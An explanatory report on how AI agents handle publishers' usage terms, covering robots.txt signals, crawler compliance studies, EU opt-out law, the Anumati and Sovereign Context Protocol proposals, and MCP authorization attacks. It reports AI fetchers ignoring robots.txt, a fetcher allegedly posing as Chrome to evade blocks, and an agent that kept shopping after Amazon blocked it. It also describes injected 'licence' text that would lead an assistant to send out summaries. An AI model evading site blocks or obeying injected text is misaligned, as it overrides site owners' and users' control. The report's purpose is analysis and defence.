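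A participant in the April meeting said Content Signals was designed to be compatible with the IETF's work. The two systems' terms have similar meanings, but their current spellings are incompatible. The IETF draft uses `train-ai` and `ai-use` where Cloudflare uses `ai-train` and `ai-input`. The draft also accepts only `y` or `n` as values, so `search=yes` counts as unknown. Software has to translate between the two systems, and a publisher who copies a line from one into the other will state no preference.

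Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets an owner attach conditions, including a price. A group of publishers and technology companies launched it in September 2025, with early support from Reddit, Yahoo and Medium. The owner writes a licence in XML, a general format for structured text. Its central part might look like this:

```xml
<content url="/reviews/">
  <license>
    <permits type="usage">ai-input</permits>
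    <prohibits type="usage">ai-train</prohibits>
    <payment type="attribution"/>
  </license>
</content>
```

A magazine could use Really Simple Licensing (RSL) to let an agent use its reviews in an answer if the agent credits the magazine, but not train on them. Owners can also charge for each crawl or each use in an answer. A `License:` line in robots.txt tells crawlers where to find the licence file, and owners can also link to it from a page, a response header or a news feed. RSL is meant for companies that are prepared to buy a licence. Other companies can ignore the price, as they can any other stated preference, unless the site also blocks visitors without a licence.

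### Crawling or browsing

All four signals depend on an AI system treating itself as an automated visitor. The large AI companies use separate names for their crawlers and for fetches that a user starts. OpenAI, for example, uses GPTBot for training and ChatGPT-User when somebody asks ChatGPT to look at a page. Their policies for user-started fetches differed as of early 2026:

| Company | Robots.txt and user-started fetches |
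|---|---|
| OpenAI | The rules may not apply |
| Perplexity | Its fetcher generally ignores the rules |
| Google | Its fetchers generally ignore the rules |
| Anthropic | Its fetcher follows the rules |

The companies that ignore robots.txt argue that fetching a page for a user is browsing. The analyst could open the magazine's review in an ordinary browser, which never checks robots.txt, and the companies say it shouldn't matter if software opens it instead. Publishers answer that nobody sees the advertisements, that an agent can open dozens of pages for one question, and that the AI company profits from each fetch.

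Cloudflare took the publishers' side in August 2025. It set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, told all crawlers to stay away, and asked Perplexity about the sites, which it described in detail. Cloudflare concluded that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared fetchers, Perplexity used undeclared ones that posed as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that it had only fetched pages its users asked about, and that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. Cloudflare sells protection against unwanted bots, so it had a commercial interest. Even so, it is hard to defend a fetcher that poses as Chrome as browsing, because a company that believes it may fetch a page has no need to hide its identity.

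It is more useful to ask who chose the page. If the analyst pastes in the review's address, the assistant does little more than a browser. If the analyst asks whether the pump is safe and the assistant selects 40 pages that nobody named, it behaves more like a crawler working on demand. The IETF draft makes roughly this distinction, since `ai-use` excludes content that the user provides directly. But Keller and Thomson leave open whether giving the model an address counts as providing the content. In the April meeting, one participant worried that users could bypass a site's controls by pasting addresses into a model.

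### Amazon against Perplexity

The leading court case concerns Comet, Perplexity's web browser, which includes an AI assistant that can search Amazon and buy products from the user's account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. It alleged that the assistant concealed that it was an AI agent and kept shopping after Amazon had tried to block it and demanded that it stop.

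In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its AI assistant off Amazon. The court found that Amazon was likely to win because Amazon had not authorised the access, whether or not its customers had. The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on the route the data took. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Those servers never contact Amazon directly, so the court held that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers.

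Amazon argued that an assistant which takes its instructions from Perplexity's servers is more than a passive browser feature. Perplexity compared it to a browser that fills in an address form, according to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group, joined Mozilla, EleutherAI and others in filing a brief in support of Perplexity. The Software & Information Industry Association backed Amazon's request for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling left it unclear when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

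The court refused that request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeal court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Eslinger (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, that a judge had dismissed part of the new complaint but let the claims about iPhones and iPads go ahead.

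The August decision was a preliminary judgement under two anti-hacking laws and did not establish a general right to browse by agent. It left open claims based on contract or a site's terms of service. The court also suggested that the result might change if an agent had more autonomy or if the company's own servers contacted the site. Many agents do reach sites through a company's servers. When the analyst's assistant uses the web search server, for example, the search company's computers fetch the pages, and the analyst's computer never connects to the magazine.

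### How a site can recognise an agent

A site can treat an agent differently from a person only if it can tell them apart. It has three main methods:

| Method | What the site checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | The name the program gives in its request | Any program can give any name |
| Address list | Whether the request comes from an internet address the company has published | It can't identify an agent that runs on the user's own computer |
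| Web Bot Auth | A digital signature on the request | It works only if the agent's operator signs |

Web Bot Auth is a newer method that another IETF group is developing. The operator of an agent publishes a public key on its own domain. For each request, the agent signs the site's name and the signature's start and expiry times, and adds a header with the key's location. The site fetches the key and checks the signature, which an impostor can't produce. A signature made for one site fails at another. OpenAI began signing requests from its ChatGPT agent in 2025.

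Signing requests suits agents that run on a company's servers. It works less easily for an agent inside a browser on the user's computer, because the user or an intruder can copy a key stored there. An agent that signs its requests can still ignore every preference stated on the site.

A preference has very little force, though, if a site can't recognize the agents it applies to. The magazine can't write a rule for an agent that identifies itself as Chrome, charge it for access, or show afterwards which company broke the rule. AI companies have a reason to avoid recognition, because a site that can identify an agent can also block it. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon, which has its own shopping assistant, blocked Meta's Muse from its store in September 2026. If sites usually refuse agents that identify themselves honestly, fewer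 agents will do so.

### How often AI systems comply

Measurements of compliance mostly date from 2024 and 2025, and they consistently show that training crawlers comply more often than fetchers acting for users. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested crawlers on websites they controlled. Most crawlers run by large companies followed robots.txt, but most crawlers for AI assistants did not.

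In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) changed the robots.txt rules on their university's websites and watched 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. Bots complied less often as the rules became stricter. AI search crawlers rarely checked the file, so a preference stated there would usually have had no effect on them.

TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI firms for access, found that 3.3% of AI bots' requests to its customers' sites ignored robots.txt in the last quarter of 2024, rising to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. The company profits from concern about scraping, and its figures combine requests from training crawlers with fetches made for users. Some of the rise may therefore reflect the growth of AI assistants whose makers openly reject robots.txt, rather than crawlers that have started ignoring it.

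All such figures omit bots that successfully imitate people. In the Perplexity case, Cloudflare estimated that the declared fetcher made 20 to 25 million requests a day and the disguised one 3 to 6 million. By those estimates, a study that counted only declared bots would have missed about a tenth to a quarter of their combined traffic.

### What an opt-out does under EU law

Keller and Thomson leave the effect of a preference to the law of each country. In the European Union, Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text or data to produce information. This permission doesn't apply if the owner has expressly reserved the right, and for online content the reservation should be machine-readable. If the reservation is valid, a company needs the owner's consent or another legal basis to copy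 the work. Research organisations have a separate exception that owners can't opt out of.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for detecting and respecting these opt-outs. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise that their training-data crawlers will follow robots.txt and other widely adopted machine-readable signals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The promise also covers later versions of robots.txt that the IETF shows to be workable. Because Illyes and Thomson's draft would update RFC 9309, the wording the working group is debating could eventually bind signatories.

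Courts have already decided cases on the form of an opt-out. In October 2024 an Amsterdam court rejected a claim by the publisher DPG Media against a news-monitoring service. DPG's robots.txt had blocked several AI crawlers by name, and the court held that this didn't reserve its rights against anyone else. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court ruled against a photographer whose picture was in a dataset built by the non-profit LAION. The website offering the picture had prohibited automated use in ordinary prose, and the court wasn't satisfied that software could have understood the prohibition in 2021. Today's language models can easily read such a sentence, so it might be a valid opt-out now.

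*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that robots.txt fully restricted about 5% of the text in C4, a common training dataset, while websites' terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of it. If terms written in prose don't count as an opt-out, most owners whose terms restrict crawling have no effective one. The safest course for the magazine is to refuse all crawlers in both robots.txt and its terms, though this would also keep out crawlers it may want, such as those for search.

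A valid opt-out doesn't settle what an agent may do. The code's promise about crawlers concerns the collection of training data, but the analyst's assistant isn't training anything when it reads a review. The assistant's temporary copy of the review might count as text and data mining, to which the opt-out applies, or it might fall under an older exception for temporary copies, which has no opt-out. Copyright protects the review's wording but not the facts in it, so the magazine probably can't use an opt-out to stop the assistant from reporting that the pump's battery failed in a test.

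## Carrying usage terms through a tool call

The trade magazine could state its preferences perfectly and the analyst's assistant might still never see them. Suppose the magazine sends its review of the Orrin P3 with the header `Content-Usage: train-ai=n, ai-use=n`, which asks others not to train on the page or give it to a generative model. The assistant doesn't fetch the review itself. It gets the text from the web search server, and the terms can disappear on the way:

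| Step | Does the text still have its terms? |
|---|---|
| The search company's crawler fetches the review | Yes, in the header |
| The company's software extracts the article and indexes it | Only if the company chose to store them |
| The search server answers the assistant's query | Only if the server adds them itself |
| The host passes the result to the model | No, if the server sent only text |

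The host then can't tell whether a review's owner stated no preference or stated one that the search company dropped. The search company received the header but doesn't write the answer, and the host gives the review to a model without ever having received the header.

### No standard field for terms in MCP

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no field for usage terms. A server can annotate content with an audience, a priority and a date, but not a licence. The `_meta` keys that MCP reserves are for things such as versions, logging and progress reports. *MCP Extensions* lists official extensions for authorization, interactive interfaces, long-running tasks, skills, server discovery and events, and describes none of them as carrying usage terms. None of the 46 MCP proposals listed as accepted or final in late November 2026 has a title that suggests usage terms.

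The closest thing to a field for usage terms is in the format for skills, which are folders of instructions for doing a task. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the Agent Skills format has an optional `license` field, and under the skills extension a server offers these folders as ordinary resources. But the field covers the skill itself, not the documents an agent retrieves while using it.

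A server can still add a key of its own to `_meta`. With an invented key, the medical publisher's result might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "text",
  "text": "Flow-rate errors in the Orrin P3 at low battery charge. Excerpt: ...",
  "_meta": {
    "com.example/usage-terms": {
      "answerToUser": true,
      "forwardArticle": false,
      "train": false
    }
  }
}
```

Hosts that don't know the key would ignore it, as they would a firm's own labels. A shared format would probably have to become an official extension, which requires a working group or interest group and a reference implementation in an official development kit. To count as stable, the extension also needs a client and a server, built by independent developers, that work together. Even then, extensions stay off until a developer turns them on.

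An extension would give publishers some leverage, though. Each request lists the extensions the client supports, so a publisher's server could refuse to send articles to a host that doesn't claim to handle usage terms.

A server could instead write the terms into the text of the result, where any model would read them. This is a poor substitute, because developers train models to ignore instructions in retrieved text, including ones like "do not forward this article". Obeying all such terms would also be dangerous, because an attacker could write a "licence" that requires the assistant to send a copy of every summary to a certain address. A host can safely let terms from an untrusted source restrict what the agent does, but should never let them authorise a new action.

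### Anumati: a policy, an acceptance and a record of each decision

*Anumati* (Sanskrit for "consent"; Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a fuller arrangement, in which a protocol would require an agent to read every clause of a policy before agreeing to it and to check the relevant clauses each time it acts. Kadaboina, an independent researcher, once built a system that recorded which version of a company's terms each customer had accepted. The median customer spent under four seconds on the acceptance screen, so the records proved agreement but not understanding or compliance. An agent can do the reading and checking that the protocol would require.

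With the medical publisher's server, the process would run as follows:

1. The publisher posts a policy made up of separate clauses, each of which permits, forbids or requires something. The policy has a version number and a SHA-256 hash of its contents.
2. The agent fetches the policy, checks the hash and sends back a consent record. For every clause, the record states whether the agent understood it and whether it disputes it.
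3. The server checks that the record covers every clause of the current version. If the agent disputes a clause, the server blocks the tools that the clause governs and leaves the others available.
4. Before each call, the agent writes an adherence event, which cites the relevant clause, gives a decision (permit, deny or escalate) and explains the reasons. In a stricter mode, the server makes the decision and the agent has to wait for it.
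5. The agent has to consent again if the publisher changes the policy, if the agent starts working for someone else, or if its model, tools or settings change.

The last condition deals with a problem that doesn't arise with human consent. A firm can replace its assistant's model overnight, and the new model may interpret a word such as "aggregation" differently from the model that accepted the policy.

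Kadaboina puts the policy's address and hash in the server's reply to the opening handshake, but the July revision of the Model Context Protocol removed that handshake. The obvious new place for them is the reply to `server/discover`. Clients may skip that request, though, so the server would have to reject calls from agents with no consent record.

A more serious limitation is that each policy is attached to a server and its tools. This suits the medical publisher, which controls the rights to everything it returns. But the web search server returns pages from thousands of owners through one tool, so no list of clauses attached to that tool could state the terms of each page.

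### Rights languages

Kadaboina takes the vocabulary for clauses partly from the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a World Wide Web Consortium standard for expressing permissions, prohibitions and duties in a form that software can process. Without its header and full identifiers, the publisher's licence might contain:

```json
{
  "permission": [
    { "target": "article-4412", "action": "read" }
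  ],
  "prohibition": [
    { "target": "article-4412", "action": "distribute" }
  ]
}
```

ODRL expresses rules but doesn't record who accepted them or whether anyone followed them. Kadaboina adds those records. The current version of ODRL, 2.2, dates from 2018, and its standard list of actions has no entry for giving a text to a language model, though a community can define its own actions. *mcp consent*, one developer's project for musicians, separates 12 uses, including voice cloning and showing lyrics in a chatbot. An artist can allow each use, refuse it, allow it with credit, allow it for a royalty or ask to be contacted. Asking to be contacted is reasonable for an artist, but an agent in the middle of a task can't wait for a reply.

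### The Sovereign Context Protocol

*Sovereign Context Protocol* (Panchigar, Rush and Canabarro, 2026) attaches terms to each response instead of to the server. The protocol, which can also run over MCP, sits between AI systems and a collection of creators' work. A customer identifies itself with a key. The server finds the content, issues a licence for that response and writes a log entry before sending anything. If it can't write the log entry, the request fails.

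The default licence permits using the content to answer a question but forbids storing it or training on it. It requires credit and expires after 30 days, or earlier if the creator revokes it. It has no field for redistribution, the condition that matters most in the analyst's case. Panchigar and colleagues leave redistribution to the contract with each customer.

They consider five threats:

| Threat | Main response |
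|---|---|
| A customer keeps content after its licence ends | The log shows what it received, and the contract sets penalties |
| One customer opens several accounts | Identity checks and limits for each organisation |
| A customer rebuilds a creator's whole collection from small requests | Limits on access to each creator's work |
| Customers share content with each other | A fingerprint that identifies the source of a leak |
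| A creator inflates popularity figures to get a better score | Comparison of several signals |

Panchigar and colleagues concede that their protocol can't stop a determined customer from keeping content, so they aim to make violations detectable and costly. Their way of dealing with shared content probably wouldn't achieve even that. The fingerprint is a SHA-256 hash of the content, so two customers who receive the same article receive the same fingerprint, and a leaked copy wouldn't show which of them leaked it. Changing a single character would also break the match.

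The log also determines payment. Each access to creator *c*'s work earns a weight λ for the type of request *m*, multiplied by the size *s* of the response in bytes:

w_c = Σ λ(m_i) · s_i

If *R* is the money available for the period, the creator receives

share(c) = R · w_c / Σ w

where the second sum covers all creators. Suppose *R* is $1,000 and customers retrieve a 9,000-byte journal article and a nurse's 1,000-byte post 100 times each. With equal weights, the journal receives $900 and the nurse $100, even if the nurse was the first to describe the fault.

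Creators can check this calculation against the log, which is an advantage, but the formula rewards length rather than usefulness. It also credits each creator with the size of the whole response, so if a response contains work by five people, someone who contributed one sentence earns as much from it as someone who contributed four pages. Creators could also raise their own share by posing as customers and requesting their own work, which isn't among the five threats.

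The team timed a working server:

| Operation | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Get content by topic | 45 ms | 69 ms |
| Search for creators | 29 ms | 45 ms |
| Get content by creator | 22 ms | 30 ms |
| Calculate a creator's scores | 20 ms | 41 ms |
| Get a creator's profile | 19 ms | 23 ms |
| Check authenticity | 14 ms | 35 ms |
| View the access log | 14 ms | 38 ms |

An analyst wouldn't notice delays this short. But the collection held only about 120 synthetic items by ten creators, and the server used a simple substitute for the neural network that would normally compare meanings. The figures give little indication of how the system would perform with millions of documents and many customers at once.

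### Working code and untested designs

Both proposals include working software, but not for everything they describe:

| Proposal | Built and tested | Described without test results |
|---|---|---|
| Anumati | Policy hashing and checks on records; a demonstration with two agents over A2A | The MCP version; checking signatures on records |
| Sovereign Context Protocol | A server with all six types of request | The MCP version; payments; most defences against the five threats |

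Kadaboina ran 35 unit tests on the record-checking code, whose operations each took under half a millisecond, not counting network time. He also checked nine properties of a formal model of the consent process, such as that no call happens without consent. All nine held, but he checked only small cases with up to three policy versions. The check shows that the rules are consistent, but it doesn't test whether an agent will follow them.

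In the demonstration, a marketing agent accepted a policy that forbade combining customer data for behavioural profiling. The software blocked a call whose stated purpose was profiling and allowed one whose stated purpose was statistical analysis. Kadaboina had written both agents, and the result depended on the caller stating its purpose honestly, so a profiling call described as statistical analysis would presumably have been allowed.

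The marketing agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash to interpret the clauses. Because the model might interpret the same clause differently on another run, Kadaboina recommends a deterministic program for real use. Such a program makes the records reproducible, but using one weakens the argument that agents are good at handling consent because they can reason about policies in ordinary language.

### Licensed servers and content marketplaces

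A publisher that wants to sell access doesn't have to wait for either protocol, because it can put its terms in a contract. Several companies have made this easier:

- Copyright Clearance Center, which sells firms one licence covering many publishers, added internal use in AI systems to that licence in 2024.
- Cloudflare began testing "pay per crawl" in July 2025. A website answers an AI crawler with a price, and the crawler can pay or leave.
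- The academic publisher Wiley launched a gateway in October 2025 that lets AI assistants search its journals.
- Microsoft announced a marketplace in February 2026 in which publishers set terms for AI companies and receive payment based on use.

Buyers get different things under these arrangements. Paying for a crawl gets the buyer a copy of a page, but not necessarily the right to store, quote or forward it. A licence for internal use might cover use by the analyst's colleague but not by a hospital that the firm advises.

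In the invented example, the publisher's licence has four main conditions, and the host has to do something different to meet each one:

| Subject | Condition | What the host has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting | Up to 50 words per article, with a citation | Compare the draft with the article |
| Storage | Delete the article within 30 days | Clear caches, saved conversations and the agent's notes |
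| Training | Forbidden | Keep the text out of any training data |
| Redistribution | Answers to the analyst allowed, forwarding the article forbidden | Check outgoing messages and attachments |

Because one publisher controls everything on this server, the administrator can enter the conditions once, when connecting the server, and the tool result doesn't need a field for them. But only the host can enforce the last condition, because each server receives only its own calls.

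The licence allows the assistant to answer the analyst and forbids forwarding the article, but it doesn't clearly cover the summary the analyst asked for, which is a page in the assistant's own words sent to a colleague. The administrator should ask the publisher before connecting the server, since the assistant would otherwise have to guess each time. If the publisher agrees to summaries, the host can allow the email after checking that it contains no long quotations or attached articles.

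Licensed access also covers only part of what the analyst needs, because the nurse who posts on a forum is unlikely to have a contract with a marketplace. And if an operator pays for each article its host retrieves, the operator has a reason to prefer free sources, even when a paid one is better evidence.

### Combining terms from several sources

The summary may draw on several sources with different terms. For the conditions that apply to it, the host can use three rules. It allows only what every source allows, takes the shortest time limit, and adds up all the duties. In symbols, if source *i* permits the set of readers *P_i*, allows storage for time *t_i* and imposes duties *D_i*, then

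P = ∩ P_i, t = min t_i, D = ∪ D_i

With three of the analyst's sources, this gives:

| Source | Who may read a summary | Storage limit | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's recall notice | Anyone | None | None |
| Journal excerpt | The firm's staff | 30 days | Cite the article |
| Hospital complaint | The equipment team | 2 years | Remove names |
| Summary of all three | The equipment team | 30 days | Cite the article and remove names |

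If the colleague works in sales, the assistant can't send this version. It could leave out the complaint and write a summary that any member of staff may read.

The rules should cover only the sources that contributed to the summary. If they covered everything in the model's context, one confidential complaint would stop the assistant from telling a customer about a public recall. But tracing a sentence to its source is unreliable, as the tests of LMLineage showed. A safer method is to write the email in a new context that contains only the sources the recipient may see.

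Some conditions conflict outright. The publisher wants its article deleted within 30 days, while the firm might have to keep the evidence behind its safety advice for five years. Keeping a citation and a hash of the article would at least let the firm later identify the version it used. Wikipedia's licence creates a different conflict, because anyone who publishes an adaptation of an article has to let others copy and change it on the same terms. The firm therefore can't publish a report that adapts a Wikipedia article and includes passages the medical publisher doesn't let others copy. It would have to rewrite the report or drop a source.

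ODRL lets a policy's author decide whether a permission overrides a conflicting prohibition, the prohibition overrides the permission, or the conflict voids the whole policy, which is the default. None of these settings covers a source that arrives without terms. If the host treats missing terms as a refusal, it can use very little of the web. If it treats them as permission, it will also assume permission whenever a search server drops the header that carried a source's terms.

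### Whether a machine's acceptance binds its user

Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, provides that programs can form a contract even if no individual reviewed what they did. Other law still determines the terms and whether the parties have a valid contract. Kadaboina's claim that, under this section, contracts formed by software bind the person behind it, even without that person's awareness, is therefore somewhat too strong.

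A firm that sets up an assistant to accept licences would have difficulty arguing that a licence isn't binding because nobody read it. The position is less clear if the firm never gave the assistant that job. An analyst without authority to sign licences for the firm doesn't gain it by using an assistant, although a publisher might argue that the firm made the assistant appear to have authority. An injected instruction could also lead the model to accept an expensive licence that nobody at the firm wanted.

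The firm can avoid most of these disputes by deciding in advance which licences the host may accept and up to what price. For anything else, the host should ask a person who has authority to agree. MCP already lets a server respond to a call with a question for the user, so a publisher could present new terms this way, though the user might spend no more than four seconds reading them.

### What an adherence record can prove

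Suppose the assistant records that it read the clause against forwarding and decided to comply. If it signs the record with the firm's key, the publisher can later prove that the holder of that key made this statement about this version of the policy, but not that the assistant complied. The assistant writes its own records, and it can forward the article by email without creating one. The reasons it gives may also differ from whatever in the model produced the decision.

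Kadaboina accepts that a malicious agent could acknowledge a prohibition and then violate it, but argues that the record would be clear evidence of bad faith. That is fair when someone designed the agent to cheat. But an injected instruction could make an honest firm's agent do the same thing, and the record would then make an accident look deliberate. The host's log of outgoing messages would be better evidence of whether the article left the firm, because it records each call without relying on the model's account.

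Detailed records have a drawback for users as well, because they reduce privacy. In Kadaboina's design, the server keeps the main copy of the record, including the agent's reasons for each action. The Sovereign Context Protocol lets creators see who accessed their work and when. If the pump's maker supplied documents through such a system, it could learn that this firm was investigating battery faults.

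### People described in the content

Every arrangement so far is between an owner and a user, but the nurse and the patient in the hospital's complaint are neither. If the firm also let the assistant search the analyst's mailbox, the assistant would read messages from hundreds of correspondents who had agreed to write to the analyst, but not to have an AI company's model process their words or an agent quote them to another server. Kadaboina mentions a standards project, IEEE P7012, for privacy terms that a person can present to a service. Such terms can't help people who don't know that the service is involved.

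Under European and British data protection law, the firm doesn't necessarily need their consent. It can rely on its legitimate interests if it has a real purpose, it needs the data for that purpose, and the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. The patient's diagnosis needs an additional justification, because the law gives health data special protection. The firm also has to tell people how it uses their data, with some exceptions, and needs suitable contracts with companies that process the data on its behalf. Someone who uses an assistant only for private correspondence is exempt from these rules, but the company that supplies the assistant isn't.

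Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, applied these principles to agents in a January 2026 report. The regulator holds organisations responsible for what their agents do with personal data. It also warns them against defining an agent's purpose too broadly just to keep options open, and against giving the agent access to data it doesn't need. "Help with email" is too broad because it could justify reading the whole mailbox, while "Find complaints about the Orrin P3's battery" helps the firm decide which messages the assistant needs.

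The firm can also remove personal details before the text reaches the model. To answer the question about the pump, the model needs to know what failed and when, but hardly ever the nurse's name. If the document store replaces names with codes and leaves out patients' details unless someone asks for them, the assistant can't put the missing information in an email or in a query to the search company. A colleague at the same hospital might still recognise the incident, so the complaints aren't anonymous and the firm still has to restrict who may read them.

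## Access control across many servers

Keeping the hospital complaints away from the wrong people takes two decisions. Someone has to decide whether the assistant may use the document store on the analyst's behalf, and the store has to check which documents the analyst may read. MCP has detailed rules for access to servers but leaves whoever runs each server to control access to individual documents.

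Model Context Protocol's authorization rules build on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program permission to act on an account without sharing the password. The program receives an access token, a string that it attaches to its requests. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional and applies the OAuth rules only to servers that clients reach over HTTP. A local `stdio` server takes its credentials from the settings on the user's computer.

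### One authorized call

Suppose the assistant connects to the medical publisher's server for the first time, with no token. A separate authorization server logs users in and issues tokens. The publisher may run it or leave that to another company. The exchange goes as follows:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The publisher's server refuses it with the HTTP status 401 and points to a document that lists the authorization servers it trusts.
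2. The client picks one and fetches its metadata. The metadata must contain the same issuer (the authorization server's identifying address) that the client used to find it.
3. The client identifies itself by giving a web address where it has published a description of itself. The authorization server fetches the description and checks it.
4. The client generates a random secret and opens the analyst's browser at the authorization server. It sends a hash of the secret and a `resource` parameter that names the publisher's MCP server. The analyst logs in and approves the access.
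5. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a code and, ideally, its own issuer address in a field called `iss`. The client compares that address with the one it recorded before the login.
6. The client exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token, naming the publisher's MCP server again.
7. The client repeats its first request with the token attached, as it must for every later request. The server checks that the token is still valid, that the authorization server issued it for this server, and that it covers the operation.

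Most of these checks block a particular attack:

| Check | Attack it blocks |
|---|---|
| Issuer in the metadata (step 2) | A site presents itself as somebody else's authorization server |
| Return address in the client's description (step 3) | An impostor has the code sent to its own website |
| Random secret, known as PKCE (steps 4 and 6) | A thief intercepts the code and tries to redeem it |
| `iss` field (step 5) | A dishonest authorization server obtains a code that an honest one issued |
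| `resource` parameter and the server's check (steps 4, 6 and 7) | Someone reuses a token at a different server |

The `resource` parameter comes from an OAuth extension called Resource Indicators, or RFC 8707. Suppose the publisher and the web search company both accept tokens from the same identity company. Without the parameter, a dishonest employee of the search company could use the token that the analyst's client sent there to read the publisher's journals as the analyst. A token that names one server as its audience won't work on any other server that checks the audience. The client must send the parameter even if the authorization server doesn't support it, but the token may then not be bound to any server.

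MCP made the parameter mandatory in June 2025, according to Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* (2026). It is unclear how often attackers had exploited its absence. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, calls confusion over a token's audience the most common exploit in production, but PolicyLayer (2026), a security vendor, had found no public vulnerability record or victim report of this exploit by 19 April 2026. The rule is still worth having because it takes little effort to follow and the attack needs no special skill.

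### Mix-up attacks and the July changes

OAuth developed when thousands of applications each relied on a few large identity companies. A single MCP host, by contrast, may use a different authorization server for every server it connects to, and any of those authorization servers could be malicious.

Suppose the analyst also connects the free unit converter, whose operator runs such an authorization server. The client starts a login there, but the dishonest server redirects the analyst's browser to the publisher's authorization server. The analyst sees a genuine login page and approves. The publisher's authorization server returns a code to the client, which still treats the login as the converter's and sends the code to the dishonest server. The converter's operator can then redeem the code for access to the analyst's publisher account. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains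 that the random secret doesn't prevent this mix-up attack, since the client sends the attacker the secret along with the code.

The July 2026 revision therefore requires clients to check `iss` whenever a response contains it. Here the field would contain the publisher's issuer address, but the client would have recorded the converter's, so it would stop before sending the code. The client must also stop if an authorization server has announced that it sends `iss` but a response lacks it. But authorization servers don't yet have to send the field. If an honest one neither announces nor sends it, the client proceeds and the mix-up attack still works. A later revision of Model Context Protocol is expected to make the field compulsory.

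The revision also binds a client's own credentials, which for some clients are a registered identifier and a password-like secret, to the authorization server that issued them. An older client might have sent its secret to a different authorization server if the publisher's server began to list one, perhaps because an intruder had changed the list. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the client to store credentials separately for each issuer and to register again with any new issuer.

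### Clients that identify themselves by web address

Most pairs of MCP clients and servers have no earlier relationship, so nobody has registered the client in advance. The protocol used to rely on dynamic registration, in which a client asks each authorization server for an identifier and the server keeps a record of it. The July revision deprecated this method in favour of client metadata documents. The assistant's maker would publish one like this at the address in its first field:

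```json
{
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json",
  "client_name": "Analyst Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"]
}
```

The authorization server checks that `client_id` matches the document's address exactly and that the return address in the request appears under `redirect_uris`. The same document works with every authorization server, so the client has no secret to store or lose. The underlying standard, *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), is unfinished. Its latest draft was published on 6 July 2026, and MCP's rules still refer to an earlier one.

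A metadata document proves control of a domain, but many assistants run on the user's computer and receive the code at a local address, as in the example. Any other program on that computer can give the assistant's `client_id` and wait for the code at a local port. The analyst would then see the real assistant's name on the approval page and send the code to the wrong program. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends an extra warning when a client has only local return addresses. This warning depends on users noticing and understanding it.

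Discovery creates another risk because the client fetches addresses supplied by an unknown server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) has clients reject metadata with the wrong issuer, but this check happens after the client has made the request. A malicious server can give a client running in a data centre an internal address where the cloud provider issues credentials, and the client's error message may reveal part of the reply to the attacker. Clients should therefore refuse private addresses and check where each redirect leads.

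### Scopes

A token also has scopes, which are labels for the operations it permits, such as `articles:read`. When the server first refuses a request, it can name the scopes the client needs, and the client should then ask for only those. If a later call needs more, the server returns a 403 status that names the missing scope, and the client asks the user to approve the added access.

When the server's first refusal names no scopes, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. Under the specification, that list is meant to contain only the scopes needed for basic use. If a developer instead lists everything the server can do, clients will request far more access than they need, and anyone who steals one of the resulting tokens gets all of that access.

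### Confused deputies and forwarded tokens

An MCP server can become a confused deputy even if no model ever reads a hostile instruction. The usual case is a proxy, a server that connects many assistants to another company's service. Suppose a small firm runs a proxy for a large calendar service. The calendar service knows the proxy by a single fixed identifier, whichever assistant is using it, and Model Context Protocol describes how an attacker can exploit this:

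1. The analyst connects the assistant through the proxy and approves the proxy on the calendar service's own page. The calendar service stores a cookie in the analyst's browser so that it needn't ask again.
2. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy, giving the attacker's website as the return address, and sends the analyst a link that starts a login for that client.
3. The analyst clicks. The calendar service recognises the proxy's identifier, finds the cookie and skips the approval page.
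4. The proxy receives the calendar service's code, creates a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's website.
5. The attacker exchanges the proxy's code for a token and can use the calendar as the analyst.

The analyst had allowed the proxy to use the calendar service, but had never agreed that the proxy could serve this client. A proxy must therefore keep its own record of which clients each user has approved. Before contacting the calendar service, the proxy must show the user a page with the new client's name, the access it requests and the address that will receive the code.

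A server that forwards the client's token creates a related problem. If the firm's document store keeps its files with a storage company, the store might pass on the token that the assistant sent. This works only if the storage company accepts tokens meant for the store. Anyone who obtained such a token could then contact the storage company directly and avoid the store's limits and checks. The storage company's logs also wouldn't show which program had made each request. MCP forbids forwarding the token, so the store must act as a client itself and obtain a separate token from the storage company's authorization server.

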